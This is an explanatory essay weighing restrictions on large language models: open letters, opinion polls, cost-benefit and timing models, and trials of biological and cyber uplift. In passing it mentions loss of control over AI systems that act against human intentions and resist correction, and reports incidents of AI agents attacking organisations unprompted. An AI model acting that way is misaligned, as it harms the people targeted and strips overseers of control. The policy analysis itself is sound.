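# Should the use of large language models be restricted because of catastrophic or social risk?

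## What would be restricted, and who asks for it?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language and computer code. Most people first encountered LLMs through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Newer LLMs can also use software tools for tasks such as searching the web, editing files or running programs. Calls to limit LLMs began within months of ChatGPT's release, and by September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were endorsing a slower pace of development. The restrictions people ask for vary widely. A school may want chatbots out of its exams, while some campaigners want a worldwide ban on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

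### Making a model and putting it to work

Developers train an LLM by feeding text through a program that contains billions of numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusting them so that the program gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In later rounds, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the answers that score well. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and often months. The developer then deploys the model, which means putting it to use for the public, for selected customers or inside the company.

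A limit on either training or use can leave the other unaffected. If every company stopped training tomorrow, people could still use existing models, and data centres would still draw power to run them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, a Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter post, the linguist Emily Bender cites an estimate by Luccioni and colleagues that the environmental impact of running ChatGPT overtook that of training it within weeks or months.

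A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Few companies can afford to train one, so a rule about frontier models would need to cover only those few. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters people can download, then run or alter without the developer. A government could order OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT, but it has no comparable way to withdraw an open-weight model once copies are on private machines around the world.

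### From personal refusal to a ban on superintelligence

The limits that people have tried or proposed run, roughly from the narrowest reach to the widest, as follows.

| Restriction | Who decides | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Personal refusal | One person | Everyone else's use, and all training |
| Organised boycott | A group of customers | Use by non-members, and rival products |
| Workplace or school rules | An employer or school | Use at home and elsewhere |
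| Age limits | Lawmakers or the company | Use by adults |
| Bans on particular uses, such as therapy | Lawmakers or regulators | Every other use of the same model |
| Access for selected users only | The developer or a government | Use by those users and inside the company |
| National ban on a product | A government | Other products, other countries, downloaded models |
| Pause in training | Developers together, or governments | Use of every existing model |
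| Ban on superintelligence | Governments, probably by treaty | Existing models, and new ones below the line |

Some of these have already been tried. The QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for some weeks in 2023. Reach is also an imperfect way to rank them. A pause in training could bind every major developer in the world without affecting a student who uses a chatbot for homework, while a rule that applies only at that student's school would stop them from using it.

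So a good argument for one of these measures may not support another. If chatbots weaken children's writing, that supports a school rule and perhaps an age limit, but it gives a chemist no reason to stop using an LLM and a developer no reason to stop training one. Sutcliffe (2023), an adviser to an AI ethics project at the Carnegie Council, drew a similar distinction early in the public debate. Scientists had called for a six-month halt to research, and *Large language models don't need a pause on research* proposed a product recall instead. Three companies would take down their chatbots until they could show them to be safe, much as Toyota recalled cars with a sticking pedal. Part of that case is now weaker. Sutcliffe thought the recall would be cheap because the companies were making no money from the software, but by September 2026 investors had been hoping for a blockbuster stock-market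 listing from OpenAI, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported.

Bender asks for less than a recall. Her stated aim in the newsletter is "making 'no' a viable option", and she compares it to declining facial recognition at American airports, which she does every time so that refusing stays easy for other people. She also argues that people who use these systems, even once, help companies to justify training more models and putting up more data centres. This persuaded someone who ran a role-playing game and wanted her view on using an image generator to draw the characters, though her points about stolen art, exploited workers and energy had not. If the argument is right, personal refusal also restricts development slightly. Whether it is right depends on how far companies' plans respond to this kind of demand.

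### The open letters, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call for restrictions came in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders urged AI companies to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). They cited "profound risks to society and humanity" but did not ask anybody to stop using ChatGPT. The leading companies did not pause their training.

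On 30 May 2023 more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The statement contains no request for restrictions, which may be why people building the technology could sign it.

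The call of October 2025 was much more definite. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would be lifted only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and the early signatories ranged from the Duke and Duchess of Sussex to Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement does not oppose everyday use of AI, and the institute's accompanying release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says that AI tools could help to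 solve humanity's most pressing problems.

Calls to restrict AI multiplied in 2026, and many came from inside the industry. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option of a slowdown in case they needed it, and were not yet asking for one. By early September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace, and within nine hours Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had publicly endorsed it. Berkowitz cautioned that it was unclear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant or would follow through.

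Outside the companies, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but also called for practical measures. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, led by online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers between them, called for a global slowdown by international agreement. In late November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman asking how many more of the industry's own engineers would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated it.

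Almost all of these appeals concern development. People who want existing models to be used less, such as Sutcliffe and Bender, have mostly argued for this separately.

### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 about the pace of AI development in the United States (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the wording quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly under half said so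 of competing with China, the usual argument against slowing down.

The headline figure is similar when the question is worded differently. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a February survey, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Pew also recorded "not sure" answers (16%), which seem to have drawn from the other two options rather than from "too quickly". The survey date shows that a majority was already uneasy well before the alarms of the summer and autumn.

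People who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily want it halted, though. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, respondents chose among four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, had a similar main result. Respondents preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

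Support for a halt looks higher in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), where 67% were in favour and 16% against. But the question attributed the idea to "some experts" and described a temporary pause, "until stronger regulations are in place", on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. It asked only whether respondents favoured or opposed that proposal, and some might well have chosen a milder option if they had been offered one.

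None of these questions was about whether people should lose the chatbots they already have. The closest evidence is on attitudes to AI in daily life, which are fairly negative. Quinnipiac found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expect the opposite. On a different question, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and that nearly half of adults under 30 think so. Someone can hold that view and still use ChatGPT at work, or object to being banned from using it.

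### Catastrophe, social harm and the quarrel between them

The reasons for restriction concern two kinds of risk, catastrophic and social. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, lasting collapse or human extinction. For example, someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, or people might lose control of AI systems that act against human intentions and can no longer be stopped or corrected. Social risk covers less severe harm, much of it already happening, such as lost jobs and skills, higher electricity prices near data centres, false information, and chatbots that encourage vulnerable people in plans to harm themselves.

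People have long disagreed about whether the two grounds for restriction compete. Goudarzi reports that on the day of the extinction statement, Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract the public from data theft, wasted energy, bias and a polluted supply of information. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later developed the argument in their book *The AI Con*. They write that people who work on present harms "start from the position of civil and human rights", while people in AI safety start from "concern about fake scenarios". On that view, the two camps have no shared cause because one is worried about something imaginary.

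In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) quotes that passage and disagrees with it. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, discloses that he stands to gain financially if LLMs succeed and says readers should take this into account. They should, although much of the essay lists harms that his own industry has caused or may cause. He compares the debate to a protest outside a coal-fired power station, where some protesters live nearby and breathe the soot, while others live far away and worry about the climate over the coming decades. Counter-protesters across the road want their electricity and don't care about either concern. Carlini thinks the first two groups are natural allies, as are people worried about the current harms of LLMs and people worried about future ones.

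The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that the distant danger is real, which Bender and Hanna dispute. It also has a practical weakness. Soot and carbon dioxide come from the same plant, so closing it stops both. With LLMs, most present harms come from products already in use, while the worst fears concern future models, so a measure can address one and do nothing about the other.

Carlini offers other arguments besides the analogy. He writes that he wants to recruit people who now spend their time making models more capable, rather than move researchers from present harms to future ones. At the language-model conference where he first gave the essay as a talk, he counted about 80% of papers as capabilities work and between 10% and 20% as anything close to safety. He also argues that someone good at working on one kind of harm may be useless at the other, and that for now, progress on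 either tends to help with both. These are good reasons to think that research on present harms need not compete with research on future ones. They bear less directly on Bender's complaint, which was about what the public and the press pay attention to.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about how capable LLMs will become. Carlini says that if he knew progress would stall within a year or so, he would advise against working on the more speculative dangers, and that if he knew models would soon do any task a person can do, he would advise the reverse. In November 2025 he did not know which would happen. Progress has not stalled in the year since, which makes the second camp's concerns harder to dismiss but does not show that extinction is likely. Carlini disagrees with most of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts extinction.

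The two camps have managed to work together in politics. The organisations listed for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Christian and parents' groups, and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The Team Human organisers list scams, deepfakes and children's exposure to algorithms alongside loss of control. Sayash Kapoor warned in *AI Snake Oil*, which he co-wrote, against letting existential risk draw attention from immediate harms. According to Carlini, he has since said publicly that he regrets the wording. Suspicion of the companies' motives remains, and not only on Bender's side. When the four AI chiefs endorsed a slower pace, the former Trump official David Sacks, who opposes slowing down, dared them to do it voluntarily or be suspected of "regulatory capture" (seeking rules that suit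 themselves).

It is easier to agree on a declaration than on a law, however, and Carlini concedes that the alliance could break over a particular measure. His example is a proposal to make every computer chip in the world report its calculations to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. People who expect extinction would consider this an entirely reasonable precaution, but people worried about surveillance, which Carlini lists among the present harms, would consider it one of the worst things a government could do with the technology.

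## What would a restriction have to achieve to be justified?

Every one of these measures, from a school rule to a worldwide ban, takes something away from somebody. The usual way to judge such a measure is to compare the harm it prevents with what it costs. A restriction on LLMs passes this break-even test if

Δp × L + H > B + C

Δp ("delta p") is how much the restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. H is the ordinary harm avoided, such as lost skills or false information. B is the benefits that people lose. C is the cost of enforcement plus the damage from displacement, when users or developers move to another product, country or hidden channel.

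Δp is the amount by which a restriction lowers the risk of catastrophe, though people often argue as if it were the total risk. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and a law would reduce that to 9.9%. Δp is then 1 in 1,000, and the remaining 9.9% is no argument for the law, because it remains with or without it. A ban on chatbots in schools would hardly change what developers build, so its Δp is close to zero. Even for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%, the case for such a ban depends on whether H is greater than B + C. Δp can also be negative, for example if a national ban moved frontier development to less careful companies abroad.

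### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a restriction costs $1.2 trillion more in lost benefits, enforcement and displacement than it saves in ordinary harm, so B + C − H is $1.2 trillion. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and that each life is valued at $1.5 million, so L is $12,000 trillion. Dividing $1.2 trillion by L gives a break-even Δp of 1 in 10,000, so the restriction is worth having if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points.

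If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people instead, L falls to $15 trillion and the break-even Δp rises to 8 percentage points. No restriction could reduce the risk by that much unless the probability of catastrophe was at least 8% to begin with. So at this price, the argument from catastrophe depends heavily on outcomes close to extinction, and even the risk of a disaster much worse than any industrial accident in history might not be enough to justify the restriction.

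The thresholds also depend on the value assigned to a life, though less than on the number of deaths. American policymakers use about $10 million per life, according to Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, which lowers the two thresholds to about 1 in 67,000 and 1.2%. Including everyone who might live in the future would make L larger still, and then almost any reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think that argument is unsuitable for a democratic government because it would impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

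A temporary restriction usually costs less, since most of the benefits are delayed rather than lost. If a one-year pause had a net cost of $300 billion, the break-even Δp for extinction would be 1 in 40,000. But Δp may also be smaller, because a pause permanently lowers the probability of catastrophe only if somebody uses the time, perhaps to learn how to control stronger models. If everyone resumes a year later knowing no more than before, the pause has only delayed the danger by a year, which still has some value.

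AI may also lower other risks, for instance by speeding up work on vaccines, in which case Δp must be the net reduction in risk. Suppose a restriction cuts the chance of extinction from AI by 3 in 10,000 but prevents research that would have cut the chance of extinction from a pandemic by 2 in 10,000. The net reduction is 1 in 10,000, and the restriction just breaks even. If the research would have achieved a cut of 4 in 10,000, the restriction makes extinction more likely, and a larger L strengthens the case against it.

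### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The worked example takes the lost benefits as given. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI's benefits are enormous and asks how much danger they would justify. In his model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone about 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones deliberately chose a growth rate favorable to AI, and he says the 1% is made up.

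Society should keep using the AI for as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the yearly growth, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, which makes v about 6. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gained, and it makes sense to start. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. They should stop when v reaches 10.

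When that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure curvature with a number, γ. At γ = 1, called "log utility", every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. v then reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich as today, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit however rich people become, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. At γ = 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years and a 2% risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all, even with log utility, because 2% times 6 is more than 10%.

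Jones also worked out the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for a permanent improvement. Without AI, the economy in this version grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Curvature of utility | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
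| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth doesn't justify much more risk than 10% growth does, because people already have close to the most wellbeing that wealth can provide. The acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter if people might live for 200 years instead of 100, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life. The case for accepting danger therefore depends much more on whether AI will transform medicine than on how rich it makes people.

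These percentages are far above the 1 in 10,000 in the worked example, mainly because B is very large when a restriction gives up growth of 10% a year. They also assume a choice between all of the risk and none of it, whereas an actual law would remove only part. Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to a certainty that 10% of people die. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to cover pauses, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing is better than not pausing in some cases.

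Society could also spend money on safety without restricting anything. Jones (2025) multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million to get $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger comes within two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If safety research could achieve the same Δp for less money, a restriction would be the wrong choice even if it were better than doing nothing.

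### Adopting slowly when mistakes are hard to undo

Governments can allow a technology in some sectors and restrict it in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the sectors that have adopted it by then can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools may be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

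Nobody in the model knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one slightly lowers the probability. In the numerical example, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back if a disaster comes, so the sectors with the least to lose adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back and that the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

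If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage in the model grows with the technology's capabilities, and because the distant future becomes so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. This result holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

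In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. The government could correct this by taxing use in each sector, but it would need to know a lot about every sector to set the taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a simpler rule, which lets companies in sectors with low potential for harm choose freely but makes those in the most dangerous sectors wait until the risk looks small enough. In the model, some version of this rule is always better than no regulation.

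All this supports gradual use, but it doesn't show that anyone should slow development, because in Acemoglu and Lensman's model the new technology improves at the same rate however few people use it. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether adoption is wide or narrow. If people discover harms mostly by using a product, a broad ban would delay the learning that is supposed to justify it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore recommends small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit them.

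### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the harm from delaying superintelligence should be measured in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

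Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He gives them 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

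But a delay might make the launch safer, so launching today isn't necessarily best. In the version with timing, people who wait face a 2.5% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and safety research reduces x by a fixed proportion each year. If that proportion is a tenth, the best choice is to launch at once when the starting risk is 5%, wait about eight months when it is 20%, and wait more than nine years when it is 50%. If research achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk. The most extreme results, including this one, depend on counting the thousandth year of someone's life as much as the next one. When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice with no safety progress is never to launch if the risk is 50% or higher.

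Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study it directly, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. By contrast, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a newer model in which, under its main assumptions, an earlier month of delay is worth more than a later one. After about month 16 of a rapid takeoff, a pause makes things worse in this model, because the AI system already running is dangerous and new knowledge has little left to protect. Later delay could still be worth more, according to the paper, if stronger AI systems make safety research productive enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from today's systems, which neither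 Bostrom's model nor the newer one can settle.

Bostrom's biggest choice is to leave out future generations. If the goal is humanity's survival, it makes sense to wait much longer, because ordinary deaths during a delay are tragic but don't bring the species closer to its end. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, weighs the danger from superintelligence against other threats to humanity's survival. In that model, accepting a risk of a few percent can still be rational, and people who care only about their own survival should accept more. In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that people also want good lives for their children and want the world not to end, but replied that voters and governments don't usually give much weight to people who might exist in future millennia. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician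 Olle Häggström objects that the acceleration he takes Bostrom to be arguing for is abhorrent.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, most of which can be included in the break-even test. Development might move to less cooperative states or into military programmes, which would reduce Δp or make it negative. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden. A pause meant to last a year might become permanent, so that the benefits of AI are lost rather than delayed.

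### When nobody knows the probabilities

This is little use to a legislator who cannot estimate Δp. Estimates of the total risk already differ enormously, and a restriction's effect on that risk is even harder to estimate. According to the precautionary principle, a government may act anyway. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), which opposes the principle, quotes a well-known version from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, under which people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends the more modest claim that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. The break-even test is similar, since a larger L lowers the Δp that a restriction needs.

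The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection is that precautions are risky too. If a ban on LLMs delays a cancer drug, it threatens health, and by the 1998 wording that threat also calls for precaution. *Paralyzing Principle* concludes that, because there are risks on every side, a universal rule of precaution would forbid every possible step, including doing nothing. This is a strong objection to the principle as a general rule, but it doesn't count against precautions where one danger is much larger than the others. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. One reason it gives is that politicians tend to delay without justification when the burdens come now and the benefits much later.

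*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) applies break-even analysis to AI. Under "Knightian" uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Break-even analysis still works if the range of outcomes is limited enough to show whether benefits exceed costs. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, whatever the odds. But if the harm from a technology could be anything from nothing to human extinction, and its benefits anything from nothing to trillions of dollars, the method can't settle whether to regulate it.

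One alternative is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, calls AI a prime example of where regulators should use it. Sunstein is more cautious. He draws on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, who thought the rule made sense when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and people care little about what they would give up to avoid it. Gardiner gives the example of choosing between a gamble that either pays $100 or gets you shot and one that either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it's foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

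For AI, the hard condition to meet is that a restriction gives up little. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. That seems right for a ban on all LLMs, but it is less clear for a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave people with the models they already use. Such a ban would give up little if existing AI would supply most of the benefits, but not if Bostrom is right that the difference is between 40 more years of life and 1,400. Applying the maximin rule therefore still requires an estimate of B, even though it doesn't require the missing probabilities.

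### Risking other people's lives

Another objection is that harms and benefits shouldn't be compared at all, because nobody may impose a risk of death on other people without their consent. The computer scientist William Bowman refuses to weigh the harms of LLMs against their benefits. Bostrom's analogy to heart surgery shows why the objection has force, since a patient chooses the operation, whereas people who never agreed to the launch of superintelligence would die with everyone else if it failed. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. It's hard to think of another industry that would be allowed to impose such a risk because its customers benefit.

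Taken literally, though, the rule forbids too much. Every driver puts pedestrians at some small risk, and nobody asks people on the ground before a plane flies over them. We accept these risks because they are small, because most of us benefit from the same roads and planes, and because public bodies set the rules. Frontier AI compares poorly on all three counts if the danger is close to as large as many of its developers fear.

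Consent is also a problem for restrictions, because some people would die waiting for a treatment that AI could have helped to find, and they might not have agreed to the delay. A supporter of restrictions can reply that failing to save someone is less bad than killing them, as most people think in ordinary life. Someone who holds this view could still use the break-even test but give more weight to deaths that a developer causes. Counting each of those deaths as ten would lower the threshold in the worked example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

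Eight billion people won't all consent to the same decision. In Jones's model, people with low incomes should accept more risk than the rich, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom similarly expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain from an earlier launch, and the young and comfortable from a later one. Either decision therefore exposes some people to a risk they would have refused. The objection about consent is strongest as an argument about who should decide, since a company that stands to profit has a poor claim to make the choice for everyone.

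### Products that governments have banned

A restriction also has to be possible. In *'They ban products, don't they?'*, Bjarnason argues that LLMs are products, and that governments ban harmful products all the time, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. He is replying to opponents of restriction, who sometimes say that nobody has ever managed to ban progress. Asbestos was cheap and worked extremely well for some purposes, yet many countries banned it decades ago, and the United States eventually finalised a ban on its ongoing uses. Road vehicles stopped using leaded petrol worldwide once Algeria had used up the last stockpile, although some aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

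These cases show that a useful technology can be banned, as the break-even test implies. But drivers who gave up leaded petrol could make the same journeys on unleaded, so B was small. Whether LLMs have an equally good substitute depends on the task. A pupil can write an essay without one, while a researcher who uses one to search for new drugs may have nothing comparable. Leaded petrol also released lead wherever people drove, whereas the harm from an LLM depends on how it is used. These cases are therefore better precedents for banning particular uses of LLMs than for banning the whole technology, and they offer little guidance on stopping research into stronger models.

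Bjarnason concedes that such bans take time because evidence has to accumulate first. For harms that build up gradually, such as damage to children's learning, governments can likewise tighten the rules as they learn more, although harm is done in the meantime. This approach would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the evidence.

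## Could language models cause a catastrophe?

Misuse is the easier of the two routes to catastrophe to study, because researchers can give a model to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare the results. They call the difference uplift, the ability a model adds to what people could do by other means. Nobody can run a similar experiment on losing control of an AI system more capable than any that exists. Concern about loss of control rests on a theoretical argument and, since the summer of 2026, on several incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to.

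### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest laboratory trial of uplift. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with no teaching except on safety, on tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

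Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The LLM group did better on partial measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that an LLM makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

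Almost everybody had expected higher success rates. The researchers had planned for 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is fairly good evidence against a huge effect on beginners, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

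Part of the explanation is that the models made mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the LLMs more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

LLMs help beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had LLMs with beginners who had only standard internet access, on written and coding problems in biology. LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. The LLM users often nearly matched or beat human experts, though on one long-form virology test the two groups of beginners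 did about equally well. So an LLM can greatly improve beginners' answers without making them much better at laboratory work.

Neither experiment closely resembled a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. They warn that even people who succeeded might not have been able to set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. An attacker would also have to make enough of something dangerous and spread it before anyone intervened. Each of these steps makes success less likely, and nobody has measured how much an LLM helps with most of them.

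But the laboratory trial could also understate the danger. An attacker might have years instead of eight weeks, and current models are more than a year newer than those tested. People with some scientific training may be the greatest concern, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and neither experiment tested them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

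A modest uplift could still matter if the danger without AI is already substantial. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody starts a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If LLMs made that 1.4 times as likely, they would add 0.4 percentage points a year, or about 8 points over 20 years, which is the threshold in the earlier worked example for a catastrophe of this size. A restriction would meet that threshold only if it removed all of the uplift. Nobody knows whether 1% is close to right, or whether uplift at single tasks carries over to a whole attack. A filter that refuses dangerous questions might remove much of the uplift for a tiny fraction of the cost of a general restriction, at least on models that people can't download and alter.

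### Hacking

The evidence that models have become dangerous is stronger for computer attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

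An attacker needs both skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on each in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit flaws, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Claims that the two models were about equally good often relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests that were too easy to separate them.

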